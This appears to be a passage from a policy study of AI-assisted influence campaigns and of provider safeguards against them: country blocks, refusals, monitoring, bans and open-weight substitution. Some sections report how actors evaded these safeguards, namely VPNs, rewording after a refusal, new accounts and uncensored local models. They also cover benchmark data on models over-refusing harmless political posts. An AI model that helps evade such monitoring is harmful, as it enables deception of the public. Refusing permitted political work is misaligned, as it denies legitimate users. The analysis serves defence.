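Suppose a business pays staff $40 an hour to check product descriptions, and they work as fast as Musser assumed propagandists check posts. Raising the usable share of drafts from 60% to 95% would save the business about 28 cents per description. The same improvement would save a propaganda campaign about 4 cents per post at Musser's midpoint wage of about $5.50 an hour. Better control saves more money where checkers are paid more, and the better-paid checkers mostly work for legitimate employers in rich countries.

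Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per representative, but reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical employees half their working week. A firm in that position gains a great deal from output it can trust without reading, just as LKM did. However, the study can't separate the effects of control from those of capability, and Anthropic isn't a typical employer because it sells AI.

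The business could have hired people instead, so much of its gain is money saved. A group with almost no budget may be able to do the work for the first time. One person in Gaibandha produced hundreds of invented Bengali news stories and would have struggled to write them without a model, though the model's fluent Bengali probably helped more than precise control did. Anthropic has observed something similar in hacking, CyberScoop reported: AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. In influence operations, the gap between large and small groups may narrow less, since a model can replace a skilled writer but can't supply Rybar's followers.

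Easier control can help a village school or a shop with one employee in the same way it helps a propagandist with little money. In Anthropic's 2026 survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 27% said that AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. The sample doesn't represent the world's poor, since around 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics and only 12% were women. The result still suggests that many people with honest aims use AI in place of help they would otherwise pay for.

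A state with hundreds of paid staff already has writers and may pay them little, so each improvement in a model's reliability saves it little per post. Its larger gain may come from needing fewer people. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a Chinese religious affairs intelligence operation that shrank from "many teams of analysts" to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. This was surveillance rather than propaganda, and Axios doesn't say how much of the change came from better control. But a propaganda agency that made the same cut would also have fewer employees who might refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and an online shop gets no comparable benefit from a more obedient model.

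No study has measured what a business, a small campaign and a state agency would each do if given the same improvement in controllability. The wage calculation favours the business, while anyone without money gains more from being able to do something previously impossible. Neither effect gives campaigns as a group a clear advantage over everyone else.

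## What providers' limits stopped

An online shop and an influence campaign may gain about equally from a model that is easier to control, but only the campaign has to get past the provider's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid covert influence work. They enforce this by blocking some countries, training their models to refuse, monitoring accounts, closing those used to break the rules, and warning other companies. Each of these limits has stopped some of this work but not all of it. After a refusal or a ban, some actors reworded their requests or opened new accounts.

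### Country blocks

OpenAI doesn't allow access to its models from China, Russia or North Korea, and Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran. The actors behind the two Chinese campaigns of June 2026 and the Burke Institute used VPNs to get past OpenAI's block, and the Iranian institutions used them to get past Anthropic's.

The blocks may have stopped people who aren't in these cases, because someone who tried to sign up from Tehran and gave up would never appear in a takedown report. But a VPN is a small expense for a state propaganda office, so the blocks probably keep out more ordinary people than propagandists. They also don't stop LKM, which worked from France.

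Getting around a block can leave clues. The accounts that posed as consultants and offered to pay for interviews wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese, through VPNs, mostly during office hours in mainland China. That pattern helped OpenAI conclude that the accounts probably came from China. Many honest users there would show the same pattern, so it can't identify a campaign by itself.

### Why political posts are hard to refuse

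Whether a model refuses usually depends on a single conversation, and a request for an angry political post reads the same whether it comes from a pensioner or a contractor with a hundred fake accounts. The deception lies in who posts the text and how many times, and the conversation normally doesn't show either.

OpenAI says a meaningful share of the threat activity it finds falls in what it calls the "gray zone", which includes tasks such as translating texts, modifying code and creating a website.

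Refusal works better when the actor reveals the purpose or asks for something harmful in itself. Claude refused to name real people as militants in the Central African Republic, and ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying. In both cases, the actors got help with other parts of their work.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In the clearest example of a refusal, ChatGPT declined to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The user, who called the work "cyber special operations", made the request in mid-October 2025, shortly before Takaichi became prime minister.

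The plan had six parts:

- post negative comments about Takaichi and amplify them
- attack her position on immigration, partly through complaints to politicians from invented foreign residents
- stir up anger about the cost of living
- accuse her of far-right sympathies
- turn public anger towards American tariffs
- spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped sending requests for a while, but the campaign against Takaichi went ahead without it. At the end of October, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. The report said the campaign used the first five themes of the plan, and claimed that the staff had asked Japanese influencers for support.

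OpenAI then searched for a hashtag from the report that meant "right-wing symbiont". It found the hashtag in a small number of posts on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art site, next to memes about Takaichi. The YouTube videos had four views at most, the tweets typically had no engagement, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. None of this material appeared to come from OpenAI's models, though one Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated.

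The refusal probably doesn't explain why the campaign failed. The user lost a plan and perhaps two weeks, but had already written most of the plan in the request. New accounts with no followers would have struggled with or without ChatGPT, and the user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of them in the first few days. The refusal may have lowered the campaign's quality. In November its accounts switched to a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag, which a fluent model might have supplied at the start. But the staff also had Chinese models on their own computers, so ChatGPT was not their only source of help.

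OpenAI evidently didn't close the account right after the refusal, so the user could later paste in the status report. Without that report, investigators might never have known which hashtag to look for.

The same user's updates covered much more than Takaichi. According to one, the unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of the posts (less than 0.3%) had drawn over 300 shares or comments. This figure is more believable than most of what actors claim about themselves because it is so unflattering.

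However, engagement is a poor measure of some of this work. The updates mentioned over 100 tactics, many of them meant to frighten or silence particular people. According to the user, staff spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian, and OpenAI found that Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on such rumours in 2023. The user also said staff had posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident living abroad, a threat that needed to reach only that person. In some prompts, the user claimed that targets had lost followers or gone quiet. OpenAI could not fully check this, although several of the targeted accounts were still active at the end of November 2025. ChatGPT's refusal to plan the Takaichi campaign did not prevent any of these tactics.

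### The Malaysian election platform

Refusals also did not stop BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul company that used Claude to build its system of a thousand fake X accounts. The company called the platform a defence against disinformation, but in its own documents it advertised a "military-grade" system for political operations. It used census data and millions of voter records to target disputes over race, religion and royalty in Malaysia.

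The platform also ran a fake news site called "Malaysia Pulse". A model rewrote real Malaysian reporting for publication under invented names, and the site republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets without attribution. The work also included invented intelligence dossiers on an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude researched the allegations and found nothing to support them.

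Claude refused or partly refused several times. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation, and it objected to language that openly described a psychological operation. Each time, the actor negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same goal. The refusals affected the actor's description of the work more than the capabilities being built, because a tool for scheduling posts from many accounts looks much like one a marketing firm would use.

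Anthropic's detection systems eventually flagged the account, and the company banned it. Anthropic found no sign that the campaign had reached real communities and rated it a Two. The linked YouTube channel had one video. The actor had sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

A ban like this disrupts some parts of a platform more than others. The news site uses a model every day to rewrite articles, so its operators have to find a replacement. The dashboards and account-management software are ordinary code, so they keep working after the account used to write them is banned.

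### How often models refuse

Case reports can't show how often models refuse, because nobody publishes the requests that models refused. Benchmarks fill part of this gap. The most relevant one, *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 models from eight providers. Its system collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and officials linked to Russia, China and Iran, picks out claims that would do harm if many people believed them, and samples 50. For each claim, it gives every model four prompts to write social media content supporting the claim, ranging from a plain request to a more manipulative one. None of the prompts reveals where the claim came from or whether it is true.

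Another model judges the answers. An answer counts as compliance if it repeats the claim as given or makes it worse, but not if it removes most of the harmful content. This judge agreed with human raters on 92% of a sample.

To test whether a cautious model was refusing propaganda specifically or politics in general, Quelle and colleagues added 50 harmless political facts, such as Finland and Sweden joining NATO. They also added 50 accurate claims that the Chinese government would dislike. The table shows how often eight of the models complied in each case.

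| Model | Claims from state campaigns | Harmless political facts | Accurate claims critical of China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 76% | 99% | 92% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

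The provider mattered much more than the model's size. All three Ministral models, from the French company Mistral, complied 88–91% of the time, and over 60% of their answers added invented details that made the claim worse. Compliance can also change between versions of a provider's model. Claude Opus 5 complied 13% of the time, compared with about 3% for its predecessor.

On average, models complied more with the plain request than with any of the more manipulative prompts. This fits the idea that ordinary-looking requests are the hardest to refuse.

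GPT-5.6 Sol limited campaigns in a different way. It wrote a post every time, but softened the claim in 35% of cases and did not make it in another 20%. An actor who skipped checking the posts to save work would often publish ones that weakened or contradicted the campaign's message.

At Musser's midpoints, a usable post would cost roughly 11 cents with Gemini 3.6 Flash, 16 cents with GPT-5.6 Sol and 53 cents with Claude Opus 5, compared with 36 cents for one written by hand. These figures assume that every answer that complied was usable and that staff had to read the rest. The figure for Claude is too high, since staff can recognise a flat refusal in a second. Even so, refusals on this scale could remove most of what a campaign saves by using a particular model, unless the campaign switches to a more compliant one.

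The benchmark's prompts were all in English, and models often have weaker safeguards in other languages. It also tests only whether a model will promote a claim that has already appeared in state media. A campaign like the Kenyan one, which praised a minister for keeping electricity prices down, might have met far fewer refusals.

### Other tests of refusal

Providers' tests of their own models give better results. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic reports giving Claude 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them. In longer simulated conversations that imitated the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation, the rates fell to 94% and 90%. The longer test is closer to how the Malaysian actor behaved, and with failure rates of 6–10%, a patient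 actor could still get some help.

Claude helped with nearly every legitimate request in Anthropic's test but with only about 70% of the harmless ones in InfoOps Bench. The two tests used different models and requests. Part of the gap also comes from scoring, because Claude Haiku often wrote the harmless post but added unrequested advice about journalism ethics, which Quelle's judge counted as toning the claim down. A company choosing its own test questions may also unintentionally choose ones its model handles well.

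Smaller studies found different rates of refusal. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) included 18 requests for disinformation and censorship, some of them blatant, such as material to discourage people from voting. ChatGPT complied with 44% of them, the lowest rate for any category in the study. With so few requests, the true rate could easily be 25% or 65%. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models to write deliberately fallacious arguments. Two refused most of the time, and the other two almost never did.

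Refusal rates measured with direct requests may miss much of what a chatbot would do in a conversation. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal and Timm (2025) had models converse with a simulated person and recorded whether they tried to persuade that person of something harmful. Many models often tried, even on topics such as incitement, where they always refused direct requests for help.

There is also some evidence that chatbots refused less often as companies competed to make them helpful. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated the claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same year, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread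 Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025).

The drop in refusals explains only about half of that increase. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the questions and repeated a false claim in 18% of all cases, or 26% of those they answered. If they had answered every question and repeated false claims in the same share of their answers, the overall rate would have been 26% instead of 35%. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports an overall rate of just over 28% in January 2026 for a slightly larger group of chatbots. The audits are weaker evidence about campaigns than InfoOps Bench because only some of NewsGuard's questions imitate a propagandist, while the rest take the point of view of an ordinary or misinformed user.

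### What refusal costs everyone else

Every model in the InfoOps Bench table that rejected most of the state campaigns' claims also failed to write some harmless political posts as requested. Local parties and charities would be among the first users affected. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 95% of the harmless posts but let through 44% of the propaganda. None of the 17 models stopped nearly all the propaganda and still wrote nearly all the harmless posts.

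Besides posts, providers' limits have stopped some encyclopedia material about politicians that seems harmless. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how AI models and moderation systems handled ordinary Wikipedia material from July to September 2025. Refusals were rare, at around 2.5% for DeepSeek's models, but some involved politics. Among political figures, Joe Biden attracted the most refusals, followed by Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

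In other cases, refusal protects a government from criticism. DeepSeek V4 Flash promoted 67% of the claims from state campaigns but only 18% of the accurate claims critical of China. Kimi's provider, Moonshot, used a separate filter that blocked 55 of 200 such prompts before the model could answer. These figures support the earlier argument that a provider can use the same safeguards to censor. They also mean that a model can score low for spreading propaganda partly because it avoids anything sensitive about China.

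### Monitoring patterns of behaviour

Because a single request reveals little, Anthropic and OpenAI look for patterns across many of them. Anthropic runs automated classifiers over conversations to find possible violations, and its threat intelligence team investigates suspected coordination. OpenAI says it focuses on how an actor behaves over time to catch abuse without disrupting other users' work.

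LKM's sites, for example, shared infrastructure. Once investigators had connected them to one account, it no longer mattered how harmless each prompt had looked.

Monitoring can also expose work that AI had almost no part in. The Burke Institute's staff used ChatGPT mainly for promotional posts, and those posts led OpenAI to the rest of the operation. The staff could easily have written the posts themselves, so using a hosted model probably did the campaign more harm than good.

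The main weakness of monitoring is that it takes time. LKM's sites were already publishing coordinated articles on 11 September 2025, and all the disruptions in Anthropic's report took place in December 2025 or later, so LKM had at least eleven weeks to operate. It published 8,913 articles before the ban, though Anthropic says it disrupted the network "early", before it could build an audience. A former editor of Sputnik Moldova spread fabricated claims about the country's president before its election on 28 September 2025, at least two months before Anthropic acted. The Kenyan case went better, because Anthropic closed that account long before the 2027 election.

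Campaigns can also go unnoticed for many sessions. In a Chinese surveillance case, Anthropic admitted that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly". One actor got past a refusal by prompting again, and another used Claude across many sessions without intervention. Anthropic relies on the same safeguards to catch influence operations, though this case was not one.

### Privacy and false alarms

To find a pattern, a provider has to compare a person's conversations over time, and its staff have to read some of them. People tell chatbots a lot about themselves. One scam worker in Cambodia asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave his occupation as "scammer". Honest users are just as open about their illnesses, debts and political views, and a system that can identify the scammer can also find this private information.

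Because campaigns are rare, even a good detector would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 of every million accounts belong to campaigns, and the detector flags 90 of those along with 0.1% of all the others. Of the roughly 1,090 flagged accounts, about eleven in twelve would belong to innocent people. Investigators would have to either intrude on the privacy of about a thousand innocent people by reading their conversations or ban them without checking.

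Mistaken bans would probably affect some groups more than others. A dissident might have good reasons to use a VPN, keep several accounts and write the same political message repeatedly in a foreign language, without meaning to deceive anyone. A party's press office also produces many versions of one message. The takedown reports don't estimate how many people the companies have banned by mistake, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problem is.

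### Bans and the actors who come back

A ban closes the accounts an investigator has found, but the people behind them can come back. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published figures on how long banned actors stay away or what share return, so the evidence consists of individual cases.

The best-documented return is by the Russian campaign that made short news videos about Africa. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) explains that OpenAI had exposed the campaign in October 2024, when it appeared to be the work of a marketing company. By January 2025 a TikTok channel linked to the campaign was showing an AI-generated newsreader who praised Russia, although those clips didn't seem to come from OpenAI's models. At some point the actor also returned to ChatGPT, and OpenAI reported a second round of bans in October 2025.

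Exposure changed the campaign's behaviour. VIGINUM, a French government agency that investigates foreign interference online, found that the campaign's use of AI-generated images fell drastically after OpenAI and Meta published their reports. When the campaign returned, it used ChatGPT mostly for text and other companies' tools for video. Its audience remained small: its main X account had 172 followers, and its 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total but showed no sign of wider attention.

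The Bangladeshi actor's 29 rotating accounts also suggest that losing one is a minor inconvenience for someone prepared to replace it. In Musser's model, a provider has to catch about 4% of outputs, and a single ban after LKM's thousands of articles falls far short of that.

But LKM lost far more than the hour or two of staff time that Musser assumed. Anthropic named the company, published a sample of its fake news sites and gave other companies an identifier that linked the whole network. An advertising agency that sells secrecy to its clients may find it harder to regain that secrecy than to replace a Claude account. A measure of returning actors would show whether LKM has since started again under another name.

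### Sharing leads

A warning from one company can stop an actor from moving to another. OpenAI told Anthropic about the Kenyan actor, who had come back to ChatGPT, and Anthropic then found and closed the actor's Claude account. A ban by OpenAI alone might have had little effect.

Outside tips are still the exception. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report through its own detection systems or investigations. Tips from OpenAI and from the researchers who track the Wagner Group led it to the other two.

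Companies sometimes discover only afterwards that they have dealt with the same actor. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted a campaign it called "A2Z". The next year, Anthropic exposed the service that had used Claude to run over a hundred fake accounts, and OpenAI realised from Anthropic's report that the same actor was behind both. The actor may have moved to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT, or may have used both from the start. Either way, OpenAI's action in 2024 had not shut down the service.

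Social media companies also remove many accounts without a lead from an AI provider, as X did with "Tech and Tariffs". AI providers therefore should not get credit for every campaign that failed after they banned it.

### What outsiders can check

Almost everything known about refusals and bans in real campaigns comes from the AI companies themselves. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) attributes the claim about the Takaichi refusal to OpenAI in its headline, which is fair because only OpenAI and the user could see the conversation.

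Some people in the security industry are cynical about these reports. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, by the technology advisory firm Forrester, mostly defends them, arguing that they push other providers to be open too. It also lists benefits to the companies that publish them, including a better reputation and a way to show that they can regulate themselves.

Even so, the reports contain some unflattering material, such as Anthropic's admission about its safeguards. OpenAI also corrected its rating of the "Stop News" campaign. It first rated the campaign a Three, largely because several British websites seemed to have partnered with it. It lowered the rating to a Two after VIGINUM and other researchers showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the campaign had exploited technical flaws to add its material to those sites. The researchers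 could find that mistake because the websites were public, but nobody outside OpenAI could have found a similar mistake about what ChatGPT had refused.

Social media companies have disclosed more. Before Elon Musk bought Twitter, it regularly released sets of posts from state-linked accounts, and Meta has given outside researchers material from the networks it removed. AI providers would find this harder, because conversations with a model contain more private information than public posts. For each case, they could still publish a few counts and the dates of the first prompt, the first refusal, the ban, and any later return, without releasing any conversations. For LKM, the dates of the first prompt and the ban would show whether "early" meant three months or a year.

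## Campaigns that run models outside providers' reach

If a campaign runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no provider has a log of prompts, refusals and bans to publish, or an account to close. Anyone who has the model's files can also retrain it to stop refusing requests. Musser notes that a website could record who downloads a model, but nobody can monitor its use after that. According to Hoscilowicz, keeping the weights private is the only widely used way to give customers control over a model while limiting what attackers can do with it.

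Many actors wouldn't need to retrain a model. The small models Olejnik tested refused none of the requests for political replies, and Mistral's Ministral models promoted about nine in ten of the state-campaign claims in InfoOps Bench. An actor who has a model's weights can also apply published research on fine-tuning and activation steering directly.

### CopyCop

The best-documented example is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites. It set up at least 300 sites between January and September 2025, according to *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) by the security company Recorded Future. The company thinks John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

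Several clues suggest that the network uses its own models:

- Some articles contained leftover text from a model, including one passage that gave January 2023 as the end of the model's knowledge.
- At a Moscow round table in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's open-weight Llama models. He said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train models on.
- A French television interview showed code of his for running models locally.
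- A login page for chatting with self-hosted models appeared on a site linked to him.

Recorded Future is less certain about which model the network uses. Its likely candidates are two popular 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 that don't refuse requests, because they fit Dougan's description and roughly match the January 2023 date.

Recorded Future sells tools for tracking campaigns like this one, so its account needs outside corroboration. In October 2024, The Washington Post described more than 150 Russian documents that a European intelligence service had obtained. According to the documents, Dougan's sites had trouble accessing Western AI systems in spring 2024, he asked for money to build a server that could generate its own content, and a GRU officer paid him. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* also describes a GRU-funded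 server for AI tools and adds that the GRU helped pay rent on the apartment that housed it. The Treasury may have relied on some of the same intelligence as the Post. Dougan told the Post that he had no links to the GRU and the documents must be fabricated, but his later remarks support the claim that he uses local models.

This is the clearest known case of substitution, in which an actor who loses access to one model switches to another or to human labour. The Post doesn't name the AI services or say whether a provider had banned him. The new server was running by that summer, so the problem delayed him by a few months at most.

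The Post reported that output then rose sharply and that the audience grew "dramatically", from 37.7 million views in May to 64 million by October. The 64 million is a running total since September 2023. If the May figure is also a running total, the network averaged about 4.7 million views a month before May and 5.3 million a month afterwards. That is a modest increase for the months before an American presidential election. Losing access to Western AI evidently didn't stop the network, but these figures don't show that having its own model helped it much.

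### What CopyCop lost in control

The local model seems to have been harder to control. One published article ended with a note that the "rewrite" aimed to be clear and concise. Another contained a model's reply that the supplied text was unclear and a request for more information about the structured data format it was supposed to use. Recorded Future points out that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and thinks this probably makes it harder for CopyCop to publish without giving itself away. The model's small size could also explain the mistakes.

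Yet CopyCop, the campaign with the less reliable model, got further than LKM, which used Claude for the same kind of structured output. Recorded Future says CopyCop's stories routinely reach Three or Four on the Breakout Scale and have previously reached Five, while Anthropic gave LKM only a Two. This suggests that a campaign with good distribution can tolerate an unreliable model. But different companies made these ratings, and CopyCop had state backing and friendly influencers, so the comparison doesn't show that control is useless.

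CopyCop also used AI-written articles to make its sites look real until it needed them for a fake interview or forged document. Of 35 CopyCop sites aimed at Americans, 29 had only republished rewritten news, and the other six had carried the network's invented stories or appeared on social media. The filler can work even if few people read it, which may be why nobody removed the mistakes.

Dougan did want more control over models. At the round table, he complained that no existing models were very good at amplifying Russian news and said that Russia needed to train models from its own perspective. His complaint is direct evidence that at least one actor sees a model's default political views as an obstacle, and better fine-tuning methods would help such actors change those views.

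### The GoLaxy documents

The evidence about GoLaxy, a technology company in Beijing, comes from leaked internal documents that Goldstein and Benson made public through Vanderbilt University in *The GoLaxy Documents*. GoLaxy publicly offers data collection and public opinion analysis. According to a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the company claims in the documents that its "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, can aim messages at individual internet users and influence opinion for the Chinese government.

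A research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010. Defense One (2025) reported the Vanderbilt researchers' finding that the company had run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan, but added that nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control. The researchers argued in an essay republished by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that GoLaxy was already running a subtle new kind of AI propaganda. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) write only that the company "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and the military.

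That caution is sensible because a company describing its own product has a strong incentive to exaggerate. The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell but weaker evidence that GoPro worked, and the published accounts include no measurements of its effect on people's opinions.

The evidence for a link to open-weight models is also fairly weak. SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign* reports Goldstein's statement that GoLaxy uses systems like DeepSeek. DeepSeek offers its models both as downloads and as a hosted service, so GoLaxy may have used either. Either way, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had no account to ban.

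Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, describes GoLaxy as one of the for-profit firms that help the Chinese Communist Party influence opinion abroad through social media. A firm with several clients can spread the cost of setting up its own models across all of them, so it can more easily do without a hosted service.

### Two Chinese campaigns that chose ChatGPT

Other Chinese actors used an American model even though they could have downloaded a Chinese one. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably run from China, for covert influence work. The operators of both groups wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on access from China.

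OpenAI named the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its members probably belonged to a social media team at a private technology company that worked for provincial governments. They had ChatGPT write short English comments blaming data centres for higher household electricity bills. They also asked for comic strips about an American grid operator's capacity auctions, which pay power plants to be available when demand is high. The comics drew on reporting in a real regional newspaper, and fake X accounts posted the material with links to genuine news stories.

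The group's second audience was Chinese people living abroad. The group asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at the dissident Li Ying, which ChatGPT refused to make inflammatory or personal. It also asked for messages to a YouTuber in the United States who had been a police officer in China. The senders would pose as Chinese immigrants and encourage him to talk about failures of American policy. OpenAI considered this a new tactic because a real person with his own audience would deliver the criticism.

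The group also used ChatGPT to edit work reports. One described a plan for a long-term presence on Facebook, with believable everyday personas, advertising and backup accounts in case Facebook removed the first ones.

The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", used language typical of China's public security system, though OpenAI couldn't identify its employer. One user called the group's accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. The group asked for comments and cartoons that presented American tariffs as an attempt to dominate technology, and for material in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan. Some of the content attacked dissidents or repeated antisemitic claims. When asked to design a system to monitor public opinion online, ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it.

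OpenAI linked these accounts to others on X that falsely claimed hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data. This second set repeatedly amplified the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, and once, accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. None of the accounts in the second set appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. The two sets were probably one network, so part of that network got its text elsewhere, perhaps from human writers or another model.

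OpenAI found no sign that either campaign had spread. It had an unusual stake in both cases because it depends on data centres and was itself a target. It called the use of American AI ironic and said it was "not in a position to determine" the reason.

### Why use a model that can report you?

Some of the apparent preference for ChatGPT arises because the evidence comes from OpenAI, which can find only the teams that use ChatGPT. If 98 of 100 Chinese teams used local models and two used ChatGPT, OpenAI could find only those two. Its reports therefore show that some Chinese actors use ChatGPT, but not that most do. The Chinese law-enforcement unit in OpenAI's February report had also tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on its own computers.

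That still doesn't explain why these two groups put up with VPNs and the risk of a ban. They may have wanted better English, since their English comments had to sound American. But that wouldn't explain why "Tech and Tariffs" also asked for large batches of short comments in Chinese, for which a Chinese model should have been good enough.

Convenience fits more of the evidence. One ChatGPT account could write comments, draw cartoons, edit images, translate, produce code and polish a report for a supervisor. Doing all that locally would require several programs and someone to maintain them. Habit may also matter, especially for staff who use ChatGPT for other office work.

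Chinese restrictions are another possible reason. Moonshot's filter blocked many prompts critical of China in InfoOps Bench. A Chinese hosted service might also block a question about Li Ying, even from someone who wanted to insult him. OpenAI's report doesn't confirm this, and such restrictions wouldn't explain the comments about electricity prices, which Chinese censors would have had no reason to block.

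### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by four to ten months, depending on the test. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that the gap on its general capability index had averaged four months since January. Its research collection, *Open-weight models*, reports a gap of about seven months for visual reasoning in September 2026 and six to seven months for cyber tasks in October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar estimate from the UK government's AI institute of four to seven months for cyber tasks.

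Open models may look better on public tests than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to tests they can see.

For short political posts, it matters more whether open models are good enough than whether they are the best. These scores come from Epoch AI's index:

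| Model | Release of this version | Access | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Hosted | 126 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | Hosted | 129 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Open-weight | 152 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Hosted | 158 |

On the capability index, Kimi K2.6 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 but 23 ahead of GPT-4o, which could already shift political opinions by several points with a single message. The index measures general capability, not how well a model imitates an angry voter. But the persuasion experiments give little reason to think a campaign needs the newest model. In tests by Hackenburg and colleagues, adding a reward model raised the persuasive effect of the small Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, enough to match GPT-4o.

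Kimi K2.6 is too large to run on an ordinary computer. An actor could rent access to it from a hosting company, but that company could then monitor the account. Smaller models avoid this problem because they can run on the actor's own computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card performed as well as the best models had a year or less earlier.

The gap probably matters more for a model that runs a campaign by itself. In Anthropic's tests without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks. Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, so if open models also trail by four to ten months on this kind of work, one should match it between August 2026 and February 2027. Refusing to run such campaigns may therefore delay them by months.

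### When would providers' limits cancel out the gain?

A ban can take away only the advantage a hosted model has over the actor's next best option. Musser expressed this as a condition for switching. Let *λ* be the chance that the provider catches any one output, *P* the cost of being caught, and *d* the cost of generating and checking one draft. If *p*ₕ is the usable share of the hosted model's drafts and *p*ₒ the open model's, the actor saves money by switching when

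*λ* × *P* > *d* × (*p*ₕ − *p*ₒ) / *p*ₒ.

At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, *d* is about 7 cents. If the open model does 90% as well as the hosted one, the right-hand side is about 0.8 cents, so an actor should switch to the open model once monitoring costs it more than that per draft. Musser estimated that catching about one output in 500 would be enough to make it switch. Because the actor would leave so easily, monitoring can do it little harm. The most that monitoring can cost it over ten million posts is under $250,000, compared with roughly $1 million to $3.5 million when the only alternative is writing by hand.

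Providers' limits can offset what campaigns gain from more controllable models only if three conditions all hold. Hosted models must be clearly better for the task, because otherwise a campaign loses almost nothing when a provider cuts it off. Switching to another model must be difficult or expensive. And providers must catch campaigns quickly, before the campaigns have got most of the benefit.

| Condition | Evidence | Does it hold in late 2026? |
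| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted models are clearly better for the task | Small open models argue a political line well but control length poorly, and CopyCop published formatting failures | No for short posts, partly for automatic publishing, probably yes for campaigns that run unattended |
| Switching is costly | Dougan needed a funded server and a few months, but the Chinese law-enforcement unit already had local models | Rarely for states and specialist firms, more often for small actors |
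| Detection is fast | LKM operated for at least eleven weeks, while Anthropic stopped the Kenyan actor long before the election | Sometimes |

The second condition is the hardest to judge. Dougan's switch may have been cheaper than the GRU's funding suggests, because the model he probably used can run on a laptop. According to the Treasury, the server also stored the content and protected the network from foreign web hosts that might block it, so AI may account for only part of the cost. A lone actor like the one in Bangladesh might find switching harder, since a small model's Bengali could be much worse than Claude's. None of the published experiments tested that.

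If a ban exposes the whole campaign, as LKM's did, *P* could be thousands of dollars instead of an hour or two of wages. If a provider catches one output in 9,000, close to the rate implied by LKM's single known ban, a campaign of short posts should switch to the slightly worse open model when a ban costs it more than about $70. By this reasoning, many of the actors in takedown reports should already have stopped using hosted models. They may underestimate the risk or value convenience more than this calculation assumes.

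### The value of catching campaigns on hosted models

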